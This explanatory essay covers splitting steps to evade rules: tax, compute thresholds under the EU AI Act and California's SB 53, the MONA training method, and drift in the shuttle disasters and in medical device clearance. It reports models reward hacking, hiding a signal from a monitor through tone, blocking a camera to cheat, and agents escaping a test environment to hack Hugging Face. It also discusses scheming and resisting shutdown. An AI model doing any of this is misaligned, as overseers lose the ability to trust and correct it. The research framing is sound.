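- The *binding commitment test* combines the steps if, when taking the first, the parties were already under a legal obligation to take the rest.
- The *mutual interdependence test* combines them if the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.
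- The *end result test* combines them if the parties intended from the start to reach a particular result by way of all the steps.

The binding commitment test is the easiest to apply and to avoid, since the parties can leave the later steps out of the contract. The Supreme Court used it in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company distributed about 57% of the shares in a new company in 1961 and the rest in 1963. Here the shareholders wanted the steps combined, because a single distribution of all the shares would have been tax-free. The Court refused because nothing in 1961 had obliged the company to distribute the rest.

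The interdependence test may be the most useful of the three for AI agents, because it doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. If an AI opens one well and lays a pipe big enough for five, a reviewer can see from this first step that the pipe makes little sense unless four more wells are coming. The test would miss a series of wells that each make sense alone.

### The errors each rule makes

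These rules differ in which steps they join, over what period, and whether anyone has to prove a purpose.

| Rule | What the steps must share | Period | Purpose matters? | Fixed or case by case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US cash report | Customer | One business day | No | Fixed |
| Structuring offence | Aim of avoiding the report | No set limit | Yes | Case by case |
| EU environmental assessment | Combined effect | No set limit | No | Case by case |
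| EU merger rule | Buyer and seller | Two years | No | Fixed |
| US merger guidelines | Pattern of acquisitions | No set limit | As evidence | Case by case |
| Tax, binding commitment | Legal obligation | No set limit | No | Mostly fixed |
| Tax, interdependence | Dependence on each other | No set limit | No | Case by case |
| Tax, end result | Intended outcome | No set limit | Yes | Case by case |

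To compare the errors of different rules for grouping steps, suppose a regulator reviews any project that would take more than 3 units of water a day from an aquifer that recharges at 8 units a day. Each new well takes 2 units a day, so a single well needs no review. Five wells take 10 units a day, more than the aquifer recharges, which eventually lets in salt water. The regulator could count wells as one project if they have the same owner and open in the same year, if they belong to a common plan, or if they draw on the same aquifer.

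| Situation | Same owner and year | Common plan | Same aquifer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company opens five wells on the aquifer in a month, as planned | Review | Review | Review |
| One company plans five wells and opens one every 13 months | No review | Review, if someone can prove the plan | Review |
| Five unrelated companies open one well each on the aquifer | No review | No review | Review |
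| One company opens one well on each of five aquifers, for unrelated customers | Review | No review | No review |

The last situation is harmless because each aquifer loses only 2 of the 8 units it gains, so the rule about owners causes an unnecessary review there. That rule also misses two of the three harmful cases. The rule about the aquifer gets all four right, but only if the regulator knows where the water comes from and keeps a record of every well.

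Rules about purpose are also harder to apply to AI systems. No one could prove the purpose of pumps controlled by a single line of code, and a more capable system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. An effect such as a falling water level is easier to establish. Where effects are hard to measure, a purpose rule can still serve as a reason to look more closely. The cash seizures went wrong mainly because the IRS could take someone's savings on suspicion of a purpose. A broad rule that depends on judgement does less damage if it leads first to an inquiry. A fixed rule can safely trigger automatic consequences, as long as people can tell in advance whether it applies to them.

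### How AI laws count computing

Several AI laws apply extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, or *compute*, measured in arithmetic operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. Developers train models in stages, often using other models, so the laws also need to define which computing counts toward each model's total.

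Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a model begins with its large *pre-training* run, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Everything the provider does to it afterwards, including *fine-tuning* (further training for particular tasks or behaviour), counts as part of the same model. So a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages and giving each stage a new name.

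SB 53 reaches the same result in a single, less detailed sentence, which adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

| Computing used to | Counts in the EU? | Counts in California? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-train the model | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it, if the developer does so | Yes | Yes |
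| Generate private training data with AI | Yes, even for discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generate training data that is publicly accessible | No | Not mentioned |
| Train a larger model that then teaches this one | No | Not mentioned |
| Train a separate model that grades its answers | No | Not mentioned |
| Run failed experiments | No | Not mentioned |

A company can bring a model below the EU's computing threshold by publishing training data it generated. Suppose the company uses $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pre-training, $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ for later training and $10^{24}$ to generate private training data. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, just above the threshold. If the company makes the data public, it can leave out the computing that produced it, and the total drops to $9.5 \times 10^{24}$, although the model is the same. The European Commission excludes public data because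 developers may be unable to tell AI-generated text from the rest of what they find online.

Providers' estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30%, so an honest report of $9 \times 10^{24}$ could describe a model that actually took $1.17 \times 10^{25}$.

The biggest omission is probably *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If a developer uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a large model and then $5 \times 10^{24}$ to distill a small one from it, only the second figure counts for the small model. But counting both would put every small model that learned from a large one above the threshold, however weak it was. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 took a middle course by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

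According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, so the method of counting the rest hardly mattered. Developers now get much more of a model's ability from distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, so the choice of what to count matters more.

### When someone else modifies the model

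Under the EU guidelines, a company that significantly modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Regulators judge significance case by case, but they generally presume that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A company that can't find out the original figure uses fallback thresholds instead (Slaughter and May, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

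This rule combines a fixed threshold with judgement, and a large change can stay under the threshold if it is split into smaller ones. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the computing already behind the version it received. Each addition is below one third, so the presumption applies to none of the companies, even though the final model has nearly 2.9 times as much computing behind it as the original. A regulator could still find that one of the changes was significant, but only after noticing it.

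California's SB 53 has a different gap, because a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and an unrelated company continues the training with another $6 \times 10^{25}$. The total is above the $10^{26}$ threshold, but on a literal reading of the law, neither company is a frontier developer. The law does combine the revenue of affiliated companies to determine whether a developer has heavier duties.

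### Capable models below the line

A model can fall below a compute threshold without any splitting. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. So these models would be below California's threshold even though SB 53 counts those stages.

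SB 53 requires a published transparency report for each new frontier model, but not for a model below its compute threshold, however capable. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would fall below that threshold but well above the EU's.

The statement also weakens an argument against lower thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers. He said leading models use roughly $10^{27}$, a hundred times more (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). For most of the 2026 Claude models, the gap is less than ten times. His worry about cost is still reasonable because a low threshold covers more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would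 exceed $10^{25}$ FLOPs by the end of 2028.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to evaluate and assess for risk. The EU partly does this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, and a provider whose model is above it can contest the classification. California has left more undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still has to make, and a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

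Two proposals would avoid some of the counting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Because this measures a result, the number of steps a developer took to reach it doesn't matter. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could move more of its training into that later stage. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing by type of work, including research, customer use and monitoring. A limit on the research share would then apply however the company divided the work among models, but it would still miss work split among several companies.

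### One incident or many

SB 53 also sets a threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". The definition includes no test for when several events count as one incident.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it.

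A rule about single incidents is a same-event rule. Like the daily cash total, it can miss what is spread over time, and it has no structuring offence to back it up. If a model's faulty medical advice killed 80 people in one hospital on one night, that would probably be one incident. If the same fault killed two people in each of 40 hospitals over a year, the state could treat it as 40 incidents, each far below the threshold. Grouping incidents by cause would count these deaths together, but someone would first have to collect reports of the small incidents.

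## Reducing an AI system's incentive to plan harm across steps

An aggregation rule catches a harmful plan only if someone realises that its steps are connected, and a capable AI system may find plans that no reviewer recognises. Developers can also try to train the system so that it gains nothing from such plans. In reinforcement learning, what the system learns depends on how long after an action rewards still count towards that action.

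### What a time limit teaches

Developers usually train these systems in episodes of finite length. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how the stopping rule affects which policy is best. In its simplest example, a system can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and the system loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. If the system's input includes the time left, its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the first penalty.

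A known ending can also make risks worth taking. In another example, a car stuck in a queue can wait, which moves it forward one place with 50% probability, or overtake, which does so with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a crash. If the car has one place to go, waiting succeeds 99.9% of the time with ten steps left, but overtaking is the better choice with only one step left. A simulated one-legged robot similarly learned to throw itself forward just before its time ran out, gaining distance even though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

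Developers can treat the time limit as a true ending or as a mere cut-off. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the learning algorithm moves its estimate of the previous state's value toward a target $y$. At the time limit, the target is

$$y = r \;\;\text{(true ending)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') \;\;\text{(cut-off)},$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated future reward from $s'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a true ending, nothing after the last step counts. With a cut-off, the episode stops but the estimated future still counts. Trained with cut-offs on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million.

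Suppose the aquifer AI earns a point for each unit it pumps, loses many points if salt enters, and trains on 90-day episodes. If day 90 is treated as a true ending, the AI learns to pump 10 units a day. If day 90 is treated as a cut-off, salt on day 301 can count against pumping on day 1, but only if the AI has trained on low water levels. If every episode starts with a full aquifer, the stock never falls below 820 and the AI never encounters salt. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason.

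### How MONA works

Training a system over a long horizon can teach it to avoid late harm, but it can also teach it harmful plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem in the form of multi-step reward hacking. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well in a way the designers wouldn't want. It is *multi-step* if the high score requires at least two steps and none of them is enough alone.

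MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb E\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\big],$$

while MONA favours the one that maximises

$$r_i + A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or another AI model, but must not base the estimate on what the action actually leads to. Training works as follows:

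1. The system carries out a whole run as usual.
2. The overseer scores each step.
3. The training software splits the run into one-step episodes and adds each score to that step's reward.
4. A standard learning algorithm updates the system on these episodes, so no reward passes back from later steps.

Suppose the aquifer AI can have a gauge recalibrated to read too high. This reduces pumping by 2 units today but lets the AI pump 50 extra units later without setting off an alarm. The overseer takes it for routine maintenance and scores it at zero. If we ignore discounting, ordinary training credits the recalibration with a gain of 48 units, so the AI learns to do it. Under MONA it counts as a loss of 2, even though the overseer never recognised the plan.

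Hubinger and a co-author had earlier described the appeal of such short-sighted systems in *Open Problems in Myopia*. For example, a system that imitates a human won't imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result for MONA. The system can gain by choosing actions that influence the current state and the overseer's current score, but not by influencing later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

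### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the main experiments, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model did worse on its own tests but better on hidden ones. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

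In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly that. The model given ordinary training scored nearly perfectly, although a monitor that penalised any hint of nationality found almost nothing. This model signalled nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

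In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden signal. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide nationality.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives further evidence that scoring individual steps isn't enough if later rewards still pass back to earlier steps. Adding a monitor's score to ordinary training on coding problems delayed cheating but didn't stop it. The model eventually wrote reasonable-looking reasoning alongside code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

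The third setting was a four-by-four grid in which the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the system can block the camera and push in two boxes for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original researchers' released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the intended task |
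| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the original data show, but they don't come from a new run of the full training. In a separate test by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA also removed the cheating from a system that always cheated at first, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping a system from discovering how to cheat.

All three settings are small, and the two with language models have only two steps each. Another experiment, in which models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

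### The overseer's foresight becomes the limit

A system with no stake in later steps has no incentive to set up harm there, or to prevent it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out more generally that removing an incentive to change something doesn't create an incentive to preserve it. For example, without an overseer's score, an aquifer AI trained one day at a time pumps 10 units every day.

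Suppose the overseer deducts 2 points for each unit pumped above the recharge. Pumping 10 units then scores 6 and pumping 8 scores 8, so the AI pumps 8 and the aquifer stays full. But if the overseer wrongly thinks the recharge is 9 units, pumping 9 scores best, and the aquifer slowly drains until salt enters. Ordinary training on runs long enough to include the salt could have corrected this error. MONA can therefore be worse than ordinary training when the overseer fails to foresee slow harm.

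Basing the score on actual outcomes would bring back the original problem. In one version of the loan experiment, a summary's score depended on how well a frozen copy of the model did when it used the summary to make the decision. The trained model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole run and scores the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

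MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it can't do serious damage alone.

People can't score millions of steps by hand, so a practical version probably needs a trained overseer. Heath tried simple classifiers that estimate whether a step leads to intended behaviour or cheating. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. A system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether MONA's protection still works with an imperfect overseer.

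Even a good overseer limits performance. If the overseer scores each step by the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next state onward, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step assuming the expert takes over afterwards. But it would struggle to find a move like "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on most systems of the time. They saw a case for it where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

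### How long-range effects come back

MONA changes what training rewards but doesn't prove anything about what the system will do. Long-range effects can return if developers choose between systems based on their later results. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a system either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts a full point at the next step. A system trained only on its current reward should always defect, and the basic learning algorithm nearly always learned to.

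The researchers then used *population-based training*, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, although each one still learned only from its current reward. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same selection would favour a harmful action that increased later reward. If an operator trains 20 aquifer controllers one day at a time and copies those that sold the most water over the year, it may select controllers that happened to encourage farms to plant crops that need more water.

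Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without selection. One simple learning method cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its behaviour, so a system that cooperated today had usually cooperated yesterday too, and the method credited today's choice with the benefit of yesterday's cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the systems through copies of the environment, so that each one's later effects fall on another system. This mostly worked in the game but not in a simulated news service, where selection made readers' interests drift faster and further. Rotation also requires several copies of the environment, which makes it hard to apply to a single aquifer.

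A system might also plan ahead on its own. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that it could reason about its goals and choose a step that commits its later selves to them. Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that a system is more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if it is trained on long episodes, or on short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation. MONA is arguably the second kind of training, because the overseer rewards short steps for their long-term value. The experiments are too small to settle whether this is a serious problem.

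### Time-bounded tasks and shutdown dates

Another way to limit a system's stake in the future is to give it a task that ends. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines a system that takes exactly $n$ actions and assigns zero value to whatever follows. Unlike a MONA system, it can gain from a harmful plan that spans several steps, as long as the gain comes by step $n$.

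It also has no reason to leave things in good order. Suppose an AI runs the pumps for 60 days, starting with 500 units in the aquifer. It earns a point per unit pumped and must keep the stock at or above 400 until its last day. The most it can pump is 580 units, and both of these plans achieve that:

- It pumps 8 units a day for 10 days and then 10 a day for 50. The stock ends at 400 with the pumps at full rate, so salt enters the next day whatever the next operator does.
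- It pumps 9 units on the first day and 10 a day for the next 40, then cuts the rate by 0.1 a day for the last 19 days, down to 8.1. The stock also ends at 400, but the next operator can cut the rate to 8 and keep the salt out.

Both plans score 580, so the AI has no reason to prefer the second plan. A terminal condition on both the stock and the pumping rate would rule out the first plan. Rewarding the AI for the state it leaves could also work, but the AI would then gain if the gauge read too high on the last day.

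If a system has a fixed shutdown date that it can't change, the main concern is what it does as the date approaches. A system may gain by dragging out its task if it stops only when the task is finished, or by getting its shutdown date postponed if it can. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues on systems that are neutral about how long they run. In small grid worlds, a system could press a button to make its run longer. The researchers trained it to perform well at any given length but to choose between lengths at random, and it came close to the best possible result on both measures. Such neutrality removes a reason to resist shutdown, but a neutral system could still choose either plan for the aquifer.

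## Catching slow drift toward the limit

In the earlier examples the operator's limit stayed fixed, but in practice people revise limits, especially when a system seems to be working well. Suppose the aquifer's operator caps pumping at 8 units a day, which equals the recharge, and then raises the cap by 2% every quarter. A review rule requires a new safety proof for any change of more than 3%. No single raise triggers the rule, yet after twelve raises in three years the cap is 10.15 units. If the AI always pumps up to the cap, salt enters on day 852, about eight months before the three years end.

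Drift is gradual movement toward a safety limit through changes that each look acceptable. It has the same effect as deliberate splitting, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

### Pressure toward an unseen boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) attributes drift to pressures on ordinary work. Most jobs leave people some freedom in how to do them, within three boundaries: beyond one, the company goes out of business; beyond another, the workload becomes unbearable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

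The boundary is hard to see because hazardous plants have several layers of defence. Someone who skips a check saves time, and nothing goes wrong because the other layers still work. How much one person can safely skip also depends on what others have already skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made decisions about its cargo, passenger numbers, docking procedure and crew schedules. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

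Rasmussen expects two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns, to disappoint. People tend to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and campaigns work only as long as they continually counter the pressure to cut costs. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, since a known boundary may be safer than a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed.

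Rasmussen's model is qualitative, and he supports it with accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, where any drift had already ended in disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the model into a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes are enough to cause drift, but not how often they do.

### The O-rings before Challenger

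The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup, with putty to shield them from the heat. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings.

*Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, records the O-ring damage after each flight and how NASA's later launch reviews treated it. The table lists every earlier flight with measured erosion of a primary O-ring. Field joints connect sections of the rocket casing, and nozzle joints connect the casing to the nozzle.

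| Flight | Deepest erosion (inches) | Joint | Treatment in later launch reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, November 1981 | 0.053 | Field | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 10, February 1984 | 0.040 | Field | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 11, April 1984 | 0.034 | Nozzle | Left out of the top-level review |
| 12, August 1984 | 0.046 | Nozzle | "Allowable" erosion |
| 15, January 1985 | 0.038 | Field | "Acceptable risk" |
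| 16, April 1985 | 0.068 | Nozzle | No mention found |
| 17, April 1985 | 0.171 | Nozzle | Problem "closed" |
| 18, June 1985 | 0.023 | Nozzle | No mention found |
| 20, August 1985 | 0.064 | Nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 22, October 1985 | 0.075 | Nozzle | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23, November 1985 | 0.039 | Nozzle | No anomalies reported at the top level |
| 24, January 1986 | 0.011 | Nozzle | No anomalies reported at the top level |

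After the tenth space shuttle flight, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. NASA treated the difference as a safety margin and kept flying.

On Flight 17, erosion was almost twice the predicted maximum. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* explains that the calculation assumed the primary ring would seal, and this one never did. Gas had also eroded the backup ring by 0.032 inches. NASA concluded that putty had hidden a faulty seal during the leak test before launch, and that a test at higher pressure would prevent a recurrence. A week after engineers found the damage, participants in the top-level review heard that the problem was closed, along with a new argument for accepting damage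 to the backup ring.

The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, also placed a formal launch constraint on the problem, then waived it for every later flight. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the prediction had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar prediction for the field joint was suspect too.

The 0.075 inches of ring erosion on flight 22 would have been a record before flight 17, but by then it was within accepted experience. The leak test also added to the damage, because higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% at the original test pressure to 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second.

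Monitoring erosion depth would not have been enough to prevent the accident. Challenger failed at a field joint, and the worst earlier erosion in a field joint was on flight 2. The last flight was much colder than any before it, with a joint temperature of 31°F compared with a previous low of 53°F on flight 15. In a 1985 bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact as the metal surfaces moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

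### How each decision became the next standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying these decisions in NASA's documents. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes a sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and NASA flew again. When the flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*.

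This account contradicts the Commission's. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which a player knows that each turn could be fatal. Vaughan found that the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared routinely in NASA's paperwork for many shuttle parts, and that waivers were documented exceptions granted after an extra review. Before the final launch, managers and engineers, including engineers who later opposed that launch, had agreed that the boosters were safe enough to fly. Vaughan concludes that the disaster came from a mistake made largely by people who were following the rules.

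Review procedures can fail to stop drift. NASA reviewed every launch at several levels, but each level depended on the analysis from the one below. The bottom level spent a day arguing over a thick package of charts, and the top level spent ten minutes on two pages. The warning signs were also confusing. A flight with damage might be followed by several without any, and once damage became common, it looked normal.

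### The same pattern before Columbia

In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had accepted foam strikes in much the same way as O-ring damage, though the original design allowed for neither. In both cases, the first decision to tolerate the damage set a precedent, and the range of accepted experience then stretched like an "elastic waistband" to fit larger deviations.

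In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same place. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. According to the Board, NASA examined the strikes one at a time, and each decision seemed correct on its own.

Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that after Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies so that it could track trends, and created a new safety office. But local safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, and later budget cuts undid other improvements. One new procedure even made drift easier. To focus attention on unfamiliar problems, NASA started labelling familiar ones "in-family", a reassuring label that it applied to foam strikes.

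### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

The warnings that investigators pick out after an accident were mixed in with many others before it. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same official criticality rating as the boosters, and NASA flew with known flaws in many components. Investigators look hardest at accepted flaws that led to disaster, so normalization may seem a better predictor of accidents than it is. The Columbia Board accepts part of this objection, writing that the Russian roulette comparison is possible only in hindsight and that the significance of the foam and O-ring damage became clear only after people had died.

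In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint on flight 17 and cause a loss of life. The memo suggests that some people did see the danger, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Vaughan found that its most alarming word, "catastrophe", was a standard NASA category, and that Boisjoly still considered the boosters an acceptable risk at the time.

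A better reply relies on what NASA had written down in advance. The design allowed no erosion, but flight 2 had some. The later analysis allowed 0.090 inches, and flight 17 exceeded that. Comparing each flight with the earlier document was enough to recognise the departure.

The objection is right that nobody could have known which flaw would destroy a shuttle, but people could have seen that the standard was shifting. A rule that grounded the shuttle after every departure from its design would have caused many delays over harmless flaws. A more practical rule would require people outside the project to do a fresh analysis whenever a result exceeds a maximum that the project predicted.

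### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Drift is easiest to miss when each version has to match only the one before it. Most low- to medium-risk medical devices reach the US market this way, through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, notes that predicates can form a daisy chain, which quickly makes it difficult to work out why the latest device counts as safe.

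In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, through a chain of dozens of devices spanning five decades. The implant's maker had recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery.

AI devices now use the same route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k). These cited 141 different main predicates, and 137 of those had also entered the market through 510(k), so nearly every chain has at least two links. About a third of the predicates didn't use machine learning, so some devices were compared with quite different technologies. The median predicate was 2.2 years old.

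Almarie and colleagues looked back only one generation, and a chain of comparisons doesn't prove that quality has fallen. But small permitted losses can add up. If each new scanner may find 2% fewer tumours than its predicate, the tenth successor could find 18% fewer than the original.

The chain would matter less if there were direct evidence that the devices benefit patients, but such evidence is scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Summaries for 368 of them reported details of a study, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools for heart scans, points out that clearance certifies that a device is equivalent to a predicate, not that it benefits patients.

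Comparing new devices with recent ones helps the standard keep up with progress. If every scanner had to match only a model from 2006, a manufacturer could sell one much worse than its competitors. A fixed reference is still needed to prevent decline below the original standard, so a regulator who wants both benefits has to require both comparisons.

### When an AI model needs new tests

AI companies update their models often, and a full set of safety tests takes time, so their safety frameworks need a rule for when a change is big enough to require new tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. Another was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its 2024 framework,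 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

A rule that requires a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute has to measure that increase from the last model that had a full assessment. Suppose each new model has twice the effective compute of the one before. The second model after a full assessment would then trigger a new one, but if the rule compared each model only with the previous release, no model ever would. The rule's time limit also matters, because many small improvements can add up without any large increase in compute.

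Companies also have to decide whether to measure a model's risk in absolute terms or as *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to what people can already do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses both. Its threshold for high biological risk is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This marginal measure has a fixed baseline, so later AI models don't make the threshold easier to meet. But the framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

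The case for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain dangerous advice, withholding a similar model prevents little harm and takes useful services away from everyone else. One company's restraint can even increase harm if its customers move to a less careful company. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready.

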